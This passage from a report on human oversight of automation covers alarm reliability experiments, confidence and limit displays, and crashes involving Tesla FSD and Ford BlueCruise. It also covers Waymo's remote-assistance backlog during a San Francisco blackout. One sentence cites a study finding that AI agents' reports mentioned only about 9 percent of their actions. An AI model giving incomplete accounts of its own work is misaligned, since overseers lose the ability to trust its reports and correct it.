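The automation in that experiment failed by missing malfunctions, but an alarm can also sound when nothing is wrong. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm, compliance (acting when it sounds) and reliance (getting on with other work when it is silent).

Under Meyer's distinction, false alarms should reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all, while misses should reduce reliance, so people keep checking the readings themselves and neglect their other work. If the two effects were separate, lowering an alarm's threshold would slow operators' responses but would not make them check more while the alarm was silent.

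*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. Three groups had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. After practice there were 80 trials of 30 seconds, with a failure in half of them.

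| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Compliance changed as Meyer's model predicts. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. The first group agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, so they probably spent the extra time checking the gauge. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds.

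Reliance did not follow the model. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Their tracking suggests that they kept looking at it. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The experiment shows that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance. It does not establish that they disrupt other work more than misses do, because the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant.

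Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, without separating one kind of error from the other. Another possibility is that the alarms simply interrupted people more often, since the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with the perfect aid heard 40. A less intrusive sound might reduce the interruptions, but it would do little for an operator who has stopped trusting the system.

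In an earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where participants looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and monitored the drone's systems with an aid that was 60 percent reliable. An aid prone to misses drew their eyes away from the ground search. An aid prone to false alarms made them slower to look at the system gauges after an alert. Both results match Meyer's predictions, but according to Dixon and colleagues, the eye movements also showed that false alarms drew attention toward the gauges and away from other tasks.

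### An experiment in which false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reached a more favorable conclusion about false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and an aid warned them when one was coming too close. The aid was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments. In one it gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and in the other 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With more false alarms the pilots complied less with the warnings, as expected, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

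Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why these results differ from those of Dixon and colleagues. The aircraft moved slowly, and in the first experiment pilots typically took 7 to 10 seconds to respond. A pilot who waited after an alert could see better where the other aircraft was going, so waiting could improve the decision. In Dixon's task, a student gained nothing by waiting because the needle had already left the safe range.

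The false alarms were also less frequent, making up 28 percent of alerts even in the experiment with more of them, compared with 44 percent for Dixon's aid. Wickens and Colcombe's finding supports accepting some false alarms to avoid misses when people have time to check, but it provides little evidence about hospital wards where most alarms are false. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

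### Alarms with a middle level

A likelihood alarm indicates roughly how probable a danger is, for example with a strong signal for a likely problem and a weaker one for a possible problem. In theory, this avoids having to choose a single threshold, because a busy operator can put off responding to the weaker signal.

Wickens and Colcombe also tested a three-level version. The alert for a likely conflict was a spoken "conflict conflict" or a red border on the display. For a near miss or a marginal conflict, it was a spoken "traffic traffic" or an amber border. They found no overall benefit over the two-level version. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with three levels when the tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard, which is when they would most need help deciding what could wait.

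The test was not a strong one, because the extra level gave the pilots little new information. A likelihood alarm can help only if the system can separate clear cases from doubtful ones, and this aid hardly could. In the first experiment, the ordinary alert was true 78 percent of the time, the strongest of the three levels 81 percent, and the middle level in 10 cases out of 21. In the second experiment, the strongest level was no more accurate than the ordinary alert.

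Two older studies that Wickens and Colcombe review were more encouraging. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues found that likelihood alarms did not change tracking performance but improved responses to the alarms when tracking was difficult. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that likelihood alarms improved accuracy in a visual search, but participants had no other task. These results justify further tests but do not show that more alarm levels are generally better.

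### The 70 percent estimate

In Dixon's experiment, students with the aid that gave false alarms responded more slowly and less accurately than students with no aid. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. Wickens and Colcombe, citing that review and another study, put the threshold at about 75 percent. They add that people may keep following an aid below this level even when they would do better to ignore it.

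The estimate is a useful warning, but it is too rough to set the minimum reliability for a real alarm. Dixon's two imperfect aids were both 60 percent reliable. The one prone to false alarms clearly made students worse at detecting failures than having no aid, while the one prone to misses made no significant difference to detection. The break-even point must also depend on how well people do without an aid. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time can help someone guessing at a blurred image more than someone reading a clear dial.

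A further difficulty is the meaning of "reliability". In these experiments it usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right. With *p* as the probability that the condition is present, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

*reliability = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − f)*

In Dixon's experiment *p* was one half. Outside the laboratory *p* may be one in a thousand or less, in which case the result depends almost entirely on the second term. By this measure, the hospital monitor in the earlier example would be 95 percent reliable even though nearly all its alarms were false, and a broken monitor that never sounded would be 99.9 percent reliable.

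The US Federal Aviation Administration conducted a meta-analysis of research on automation reliability to find out whether there was a valid minimum accuracy for a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. According to the study, the tool's accuracy can look very high or very low depending on how analysts calculate it. Any minimum therefore has to specify the calculation and should preferably set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

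### Showing pilots the system's confidence

An average reliability figure doesn't help an operator judge a particular case, because an aid that is right 80 percent of the time might be nearly perfect in clear weather and useless in fog. The remedy researchers have tested most directly is to show operators how the automation's confidence changes with conditions, so that they can depend on it more at some times than at others.

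McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle icing, which can lead to a stall. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals matter most, because several of the accidents in earlier sections became worse while people kept to a wrong first explanation. The participants were experienced professional pilots, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from students learning an artificial task.

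In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared displays that show the state of the aircraft with displays that tell the pilot what to do. Accurate information of either type helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues concluded that showing the state may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who sees a report of ice can still check it against how the aircraft handles, but a command leaves out the evidence behind it.

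### Showing drivers the limits of cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a display for adaptive cruise control and tested it in a driving simulator. The simulated system was set to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. It could use only a third of its own car's braking power, so it could not keep the gap if the car ahead braked hard.

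The display combined the relative speed of the two cars with two other measures:

*time headway = distance ÷ own speed*

*time to collision = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)*

A car traveling at 25 meters per second, 37.5 meters behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 20 meters per second, the time to collision at that moment is 7.5 seconds. If it slows to 10 meters per second, the time to collision is only 2.5 seconds, although the headway is still 1.5 seconds. A driver therefore needs both measures to judge the danger.

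Seppelt and Lee represented the state of adaptive cruise control as a yellow shape on a small screen. The shape moved down as headway shrank, and it grew larger as a collision came nearer. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was catching up to the car ahead, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking. The shape faded toward gray if rain weakened the radar signal, and froze if the radar lost the car ahead.

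Twenty-four drivers each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. Half of the drivers had the display throughout. In heavy traffic, the car ahead often braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked more often in these situations, and their reactions stayed equally quick as the danger increased, while drivers without it reacted more slowly. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none.

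The collision count is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the five collisions were equally likely to occur in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16, and a single poor driver could account for several. The braking results are stronger evidence, but across rain and traffic together, the display did not significantly change how often drivers took over safely.

In the rain, the display made no measurable difference to how drivers responded when the radar failed. This was the closest the experiment came to a lost dependency, since the cruise control could no longer detect the road ahead. One reason may be that drivers could see the rain and often switched the cruise control off, which left few failures to measure. Seppelt and Lee also blame the display's design, in which the shape froze to show that the radar had lost the car ahead, but the fading color made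 the freeze harder to see.

Another, more general weakness of a frozen display is that it looks the same as a display of a steady situation, much as the flat lines on FirstEnergy's paper charts looked like steady readings. Replacing the shape with "no radar" would probably have been clearer, but Seppelt and Lee did not test that.

Drivers were also slow to start using the cruise control again after it recovered. In each rainy or busy period, the failures grew more severe up to the midpoint and then eased off in the same pattern. Drivers used the cruise control less in the second half than in the first, even when the failures were equally severe. Trust seems to recover more slowly than reliability, so people may avoid a system that has recovered, just as they may keep using one that has started to fail.

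### Trust and workload

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a simulated car that displayed a symbol, a simplified uncertain face, when the automation was in an unclear situation. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also understood better that the automation could fail, yet rated it as more trustworthy and more acceptable.

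An operator's trust should match what the system can do at that moment, which researchers call calibrated trust. Higher trust in a poor system is therefore not an improvement. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on self-navigating ships, finds that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. It also notes that most studies measure trust with questionnaires. McGuirl and Sarter's evidence is more useful here because they compared pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy with its real accuracy and also counted stalls.

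The evidence about workload is conflicting. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, drivers answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving. In the rain, drivers with the display took 2.86 seconds to answer on average, while those without it took 4.06 seconds. The drivers with the display were no less accurate. In traffic, the difference in response time was similar but just short of statistical significance. The display apparently made driving easier and left drivers more attention for the questions.

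Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, found that a display that responded to fog added to drivers' workload. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated self-driving car as it passed through varying fog, which can interfere with its sensors. Half of them saw a stylized heartbeat that sped up from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Both groups did a visual search task on a tablet during the drive. Near the end, the automation failed once, and a signal prompted the driver to take over with 7 seconds left before a collision.

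Participants with the heartbeat display adjusted their trust and gaze to the conditions, were more aware of the situation before taking over, and took over more safely. But they reported a significantly higher workload and did worse on the tablet task.

The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the participants' other tasks. Seppelt and Lee's drivers could listen to a question while looking at the display, but Kunze's participants had to take their eyes off the tablet to see the heartbeat. If so, a display interferes most when the operator's other work is also visual, as it is for a nurse reading a chart or a programmer reading code. Kunze and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Helldin and others in which drivers with a seven-bar uncertainty display looked away from the road for longer but still took over faster than drivers without it. The display apparently let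 drivers choose safer moments to look away.

### Confidence displays need correct information

In all these experiments on confidence and uncertainty, the researchers knew how reliable the automation was and designed the display to match. A real system has to estimate its own reliability, and the failure of something it relies on can make that estimate wrong. On the Rosco Poplar, a confidence display based on the faulty GPS receiver's accuracy value would have reassured the crew.

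A confidence display is therefore most useful for conditions the system can measure, such as fog, a weak signal or two sensors that disagree, and of little use for faults it cannot detect. Sarter's finding that wrong information left pilots worse off than none applies to confidence as well as to advice, so a false reading of "high confidence" could be worse than no reading. The estimate needs some evidence from outside the component it describes, for the same reason that an alarm needs a watchdog.

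The problem is worse when the automation also reports on its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that AI agents' reports mentioned only about 9 percent of the agents' actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that showing uncertainty "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight, and that researchers do not yet understand the conditions that make oversight effective. This caution is reasonable because most of the evidence comes from small studies of a few well-defined tasks.

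### What short experiments cannot show

Failures were far more common in these simulators than in real work. Dixon's students faced one about every minute. Seppelt and Lee's drivers could face up to 44 in a 20-minute drive if they left the cruise control on. Kunze and colleagues deliberately used only one failure in a 20-minute drive, but at that rate a person who drove for an hour a day would face more than a thousand a year.

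People probably catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer, as earlier research cited by Kunze and colleagues indicates. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen. Kunze's drivers had heard that the automation could fail and had practiced emergency maneuvers for half an hour or more. Laboratory detection rates therefore likely overstate how often someone in the fifth year of an uneventful job would notice a failure.

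It is less clear how years of use would change the value of a continuous display. Seppelt and Lee argue that their experiment may underestimate the benefit, because drivers who rarely see a failure rely on the cruise control more and need more help. But those drivers may also stop noticing the display, as the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked the familiar letters "DR". A heartbeat that speeds up every foggy morning without a failure following would be a frequent false alarm to the driver, and could become just as familiar.

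False alarms may also have different effects at work than in the laboratory. Dixon's students lost only part of a small bonus if they ignored a true alarm, while a nurse who ignores one may lose a patient. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments still confirmed serious alarms quickly when alarms were frequent. But students hear false alarms for less than an hour, while nurses hear them throughout their careers, so laboratory experiments could understate the harm from false alarms as easily as overstate it.

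Longer studies in real workplaces could help settle these questions, but real failures are too rare to give quick results. Researchers could insert harmless artificial failures into ordinary work, weeks or months apart, and record which operators notice them. The study would need safeguards, because an operator dealing with an artificial failure might miss a real one.

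## Cars that must tell a person when they need one

Some cars now do most of the driving but still need a person for situations they cannot handle. With partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and may have only seconds to take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software cannot determine what to do, the car can stop and send a question to a remote worker who serves many cars.

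Drivers using partial driving automation in Tesla and Ford cars have crashed without reacting in time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests than its remote workers could answer promptly.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic, so it needs a clear view. Wipers can clear rain and headlights can deal with darkness, but the car cannot remove fog, airborne dust or strong glare. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced "degradation detection", software meant to notice when the cameras' view becomes too poor and warn the driver.

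The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary of its findings up to March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed crashes beyond the original four, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Glare or dust could therefore hide a vehicle from FSD while the driver got no useful warning.

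Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on a software update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

Nine crashes show that the software can miss a loss of visibility, but investigators can't tell from them how often this happens, because they started from crashes and did not see the drives on which a warning came in time. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on.

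On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data, eliminates the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

### How long a warning takes

In March 2026 the regulator moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter it sent to Tesla on July 2, breaks the warning down into steps and asks how long each one takes:

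- from the moment something that obscures the view appears until the software recognizes it
- from recognition until the software decides whether FSD stays on
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until FSD switches off.

For each crash, Tesla also has to give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. These delays matter because the car keeps moving during all of them. If *v* is the car's speed, *t*₁ the delay before the alert, *t*₂ the driver's response time and *a* the braking deceleration, then:

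*distance needed to stop = v·(t₁ + t₂) + v² ÷ 2a*

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) and glare blinds its cameras 150 meters from a stopped truck. The driver, who has not noticed the truck, takes 2 seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at 7.5 meters per second squared. With an instant alert, the car stops in 120 meters. If the software takes 2 seconds to recognize the glare and sound the alert, the car needs 180 meters and hits the truck at about 47 mph. (These numbers are invented.)

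In the letter, NHTSA also asked which conditions the software cannot recognize at all. In those conditions the software never warns the driver, so the failure is silent. Such gaps are hard to avoid when the software has only the cameras' own images to judge how well the cameras can see. A different type of sensor could provide an independent check. NHTSA asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

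According to NHTSA, an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why, and whether it tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA separately asks about changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. But without a chime, the alert reaches only drivers who look at the screen, which makes it more like an indicator.

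The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla's website says in small print that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Elsewhere the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed those statements would have little reason to take over in fog without an alert. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that stepping in was their responsibility.

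Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026. In October the investigation was still open and covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's partial driving automation, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The cars have radar and cameras, and another camera on the steering column monitors the driver's eyes and head. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The main account is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

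In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, a Ford traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of a highway. The Honda's driver, who died, probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per deciliter, nearly four times the legal limit. Alcohol may explain why he had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason.

In Philadelphia on March 3, a Ford traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, against a legal limit of 0.08. The Ford's driver also tested positive for THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis.

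### What the driver camera missed

Ford's driver monitoring counts a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road ahead. The car then displays an alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked three times at the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, so it could detect a long look away, but it could not detect a series of short ones, even though he spent 14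 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96 percent of the trip looking elsewhere without an alert. A better rule would add up the time spent looking away over a longer period. The NTSB asked Ford to do this in new cars, and the European safety rating program Euro NCAP already gives its top ratings only to cars that detect repeated glances away. Ford's software counts drivers as attentive only when they look toward the windshield. A limit such as half of the last 30 seconds might therefore have caught the San Antonio driver, but it could also trigger an alert for a driver checking mirrors at a busy junction.

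In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver looking through the windshield for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a single image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a test driver look at a phone held in the same position in another Mach-E. Each time, the software recorded his gaze as being on the windshield, because the camera could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

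The direction of a driver's eyes is only a proxy for attention, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. A driver who is looking at the road may still be too drunk or tired to respond. Ford's driver camera detects only distraction. Its separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in steering, so that feature works only while the driver is steering by hand. Congress required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 that new cars carry technology to prevent impaired driving, but the agency missed the deadline.

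A more recent crash raises the same concern about Tesla. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, they will need to find out whether the car detected that he was asleep and how it responded.

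### Braking, speed and limits that drivers did not know

A driver who is not looking at the road depends on the car to brake. Ford let drivers use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and the NTSB asked the company to require the braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running, which would be an interlock. An interlock would not have prevented these two crashes, because the automatic braking was on in both cars and did not activate.

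Data from the Philadelphia car help explain why. Its sensors first registered the stopped Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. The software's confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver received it.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Radar measures speed well, but it can misidentify an overpass or a road sign as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous in fast traffic. For the same reason, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford did not mention this limit in the owner's manual. A driver who had watched the car slow behind traffic many times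 could reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to slow for a stopped car at 75 mph.

These limits make it less likely that the lack of radar alone explains Tesla's problems. A second sensor helps only if the software acts on its data, and designers have to balance the risk of missing obstacles against the risk of braking when nothing is there.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. A curve and a rise in the road hid the stopped Hyundai until a driver was about 524 feet away, which is about 5 seconds at 71 mph and almost 8 seconds at 45 mph. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and did not switch off in work zones unless the lanes closed or became too narrow. An optional feature adjusted the cruising speed to the speed limit but allowed drivers to go up to 20 mph over it. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, so a driver relying on that figure could have set a speed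 of 75 mph.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who it said had relied too much on the automation. It found that each had enough opportunity to see the hazard and respond. That finding is convincing for San Antonio, where the road was lit, the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (about 12 seconds) away, and another driver had just swerved around it. It is less certain for Philadelphia, where another car probably blocked the view of the stopped vehicles some of the time. That car's driver lost control while avoiding them. The Ford recorded only two seconds of data about the traffic ahead, so investigators could not tell when the view had cleared.

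From September 2029, most new US cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in the dark as well as in daylight. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. A car that met this rule might have stopped in time in the Philadelphia work zone if its driver had kept to the speed limit, but the rule would require only some braking at the speeds the two Fords were traveling.

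### Watching the driver and warning about the road

Driver monitoring uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, and alerts a driver who isn't. The San Antonio driver got two such alerts in the half-minute before the crash and did look up, but he got no warning that a car had stopped ahead or that his own car would not brake for it. Degradation detection instead checks the car itself. It can give even an attentive driver new information, because people cannot judge from the driver's seat whether glare has blinded a camera.

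Driver monitoring and failure warnings cannot replace each other. A camera that keeps a driver's eyes on the road helps protect against failures the car cannot detect in itself, such as its software ignoring a stopped vehicle. But a driver who is watching the road can still wait too long, expecting the car to brake as it usually does. A warning about the car's road-facing cameras would help that driver, but a silent yellow message would do little for one who is looking at a phone.

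A car could warn earlier, or slow down, when its view is poor and the driver has been looking away. The driver needs more time in that situation, and the car can detect both conditions. This would also cause more false alarms and give drivers an incentive to fool the driver-monitoring camera.

Research that the NTSB reviewed suggests why drivers need this help. Several studies found that people using partial driving automation look away from the road for longer and do more unrelated tasks than people driving by hand. In a laboratory study using brief clips of road scenes, participants missed 57 percent of the obvious, sudden hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one. A quick glance up may therefore not be enough on an empty highway where the driver expects no hazards. The laboratory result fits the complacency experiments described earlier, although watching clips is easier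 than driving in some ways and harder in others.

The carmaker also has to learn of failures before it can correct them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The car's BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. US rules do not require cars to record what partial driving automation was doing, and without Ford's help investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either car. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require that cars record this information and automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes.

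### Robotaxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection until the worker answers.

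Waymo (2026) gave more details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5:00 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11:00 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition, in which a car stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, and the figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* is a count of these stops. Waymo points out that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and that some had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the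 car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

The delays mattered most to the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo car. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move another one. Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city used to report that a car was in the way, was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

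City records show 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2:00 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. The SFMTA says it cannot fully separate their effects from those of the power cut, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Most reports came between 6:00 and 8:00 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Stopping new trips did not immediately clear the cars already on the street.

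### How the backlog formed

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many people were working, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers and each request takes one minute, so the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours. The workers then receive 400 requests an hour and are busy a third of the time.

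In a blackout, each moving car meets many dark signals and sends three requests an hour. The total jumps to 2,400 an hour, twice what the workers can answer. The backlog at first grows by 20 cars a minute. It does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With *N* cars, *q* requests an hour from each moving car and a staff capacity of *K* requests an hour, it levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the workers can answer:

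*(N − waiting cars) × q = K*, so *waiting cars = N − K ÷ q*

| Requests per moving car per hour | Capacity per hour | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (normal day) | 1,200 | Almost none | Seconds |
| 3 (blackout) | 1,200 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 3 (blackout, twice the staff) | 2,400 | Few | Short |
| 1.5 (blackout, half the requests) | 1,200 | Few | Short |

In the second row, half the fleet is standing still. In the last two rows, the workers would have no spare time, so several requests arriving at once by chance would still cause delays. A real company would need some spare capacity.

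The example leaves out congestion. A stopped car blocks other traffic, which can lead to more requests and make each one harder to answer. But the example shows why a staff that seems ample on ordinary days can fall behind quickly. Ordinarily the cars have trouble at different times, so the number of requests varies little from hour to hour. A blackout affects all the cars at once, just as a failed shared sensor can disable several safeguards. The remote workers then face much the same problem as operators in an alarm flood, except that each unanswered request can leave a car standing in the street.

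The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, gave city supervisors a similar explanation at a hearing in March 2026. He said the scale of the blackout, combined with the cars' caution at dark signals, had increasingly overloaded remote assistance. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, because Waymo had designed the cars to ask for help, but how often they asked was also a design choice. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young and was adapting them to its current scale.

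### One driver, one car; one worker, many cars

A driver and a remote worker both have to respond when a car cannot cope, but their jobs are difficult in different ways.

| | Driver with partial automation | Remote worker for robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars to look after | One | Many |
| Time to respond | Often seconds, while the car keeps moving | Minutes if need be, while the car stands still |
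| View of the scene | Direct | Only what the car transmits |
| Main weakness | Not paying attention | Too many requests at once |

When a robotaxi stops and sends a request, the worker does not have to notice the trouble unprompted, as a driver would. Stopping is also a fallback that a car at highway speed with an inattentive driver lacks. One robotaxi waiting at an intersection is usually only a nuisance, but stopping a whole fleet is much less safe because the cars may block streets that ambulances need. The harm from an unnecessary stop therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping, which a single car cannot take into account unless the company sends it that information.

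Waymo blames the backlog on the number of requests, and adding workers would shorten the waits. But workers could not have answered any requests if the cellular network had failed completely. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted cellular networks, and warns of the danger when cars lose contact with the people who assist them.

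### Waymo's changes and the response of regulators

Waymo has made two main changes. An internal alert now notifies staff when requests about dark signals surge, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send. In the invented example, halving the requests helps as much as doubling the staff. With fewer requests, the cars also make more of these decisions without a person, so the result depends on how well they judge dark intersections. Waymo says its cars recognized dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases that day.

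Marking the blackout is probably the more useful change. The alert depends on a surge that had begun by about 5:00 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. A company that treated the power cut as the warning could have prepared before its workers fell behind. According to SFCTA, Waymo also told the March hearing that it had increased training for the dispatchers on its emergency hotline and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

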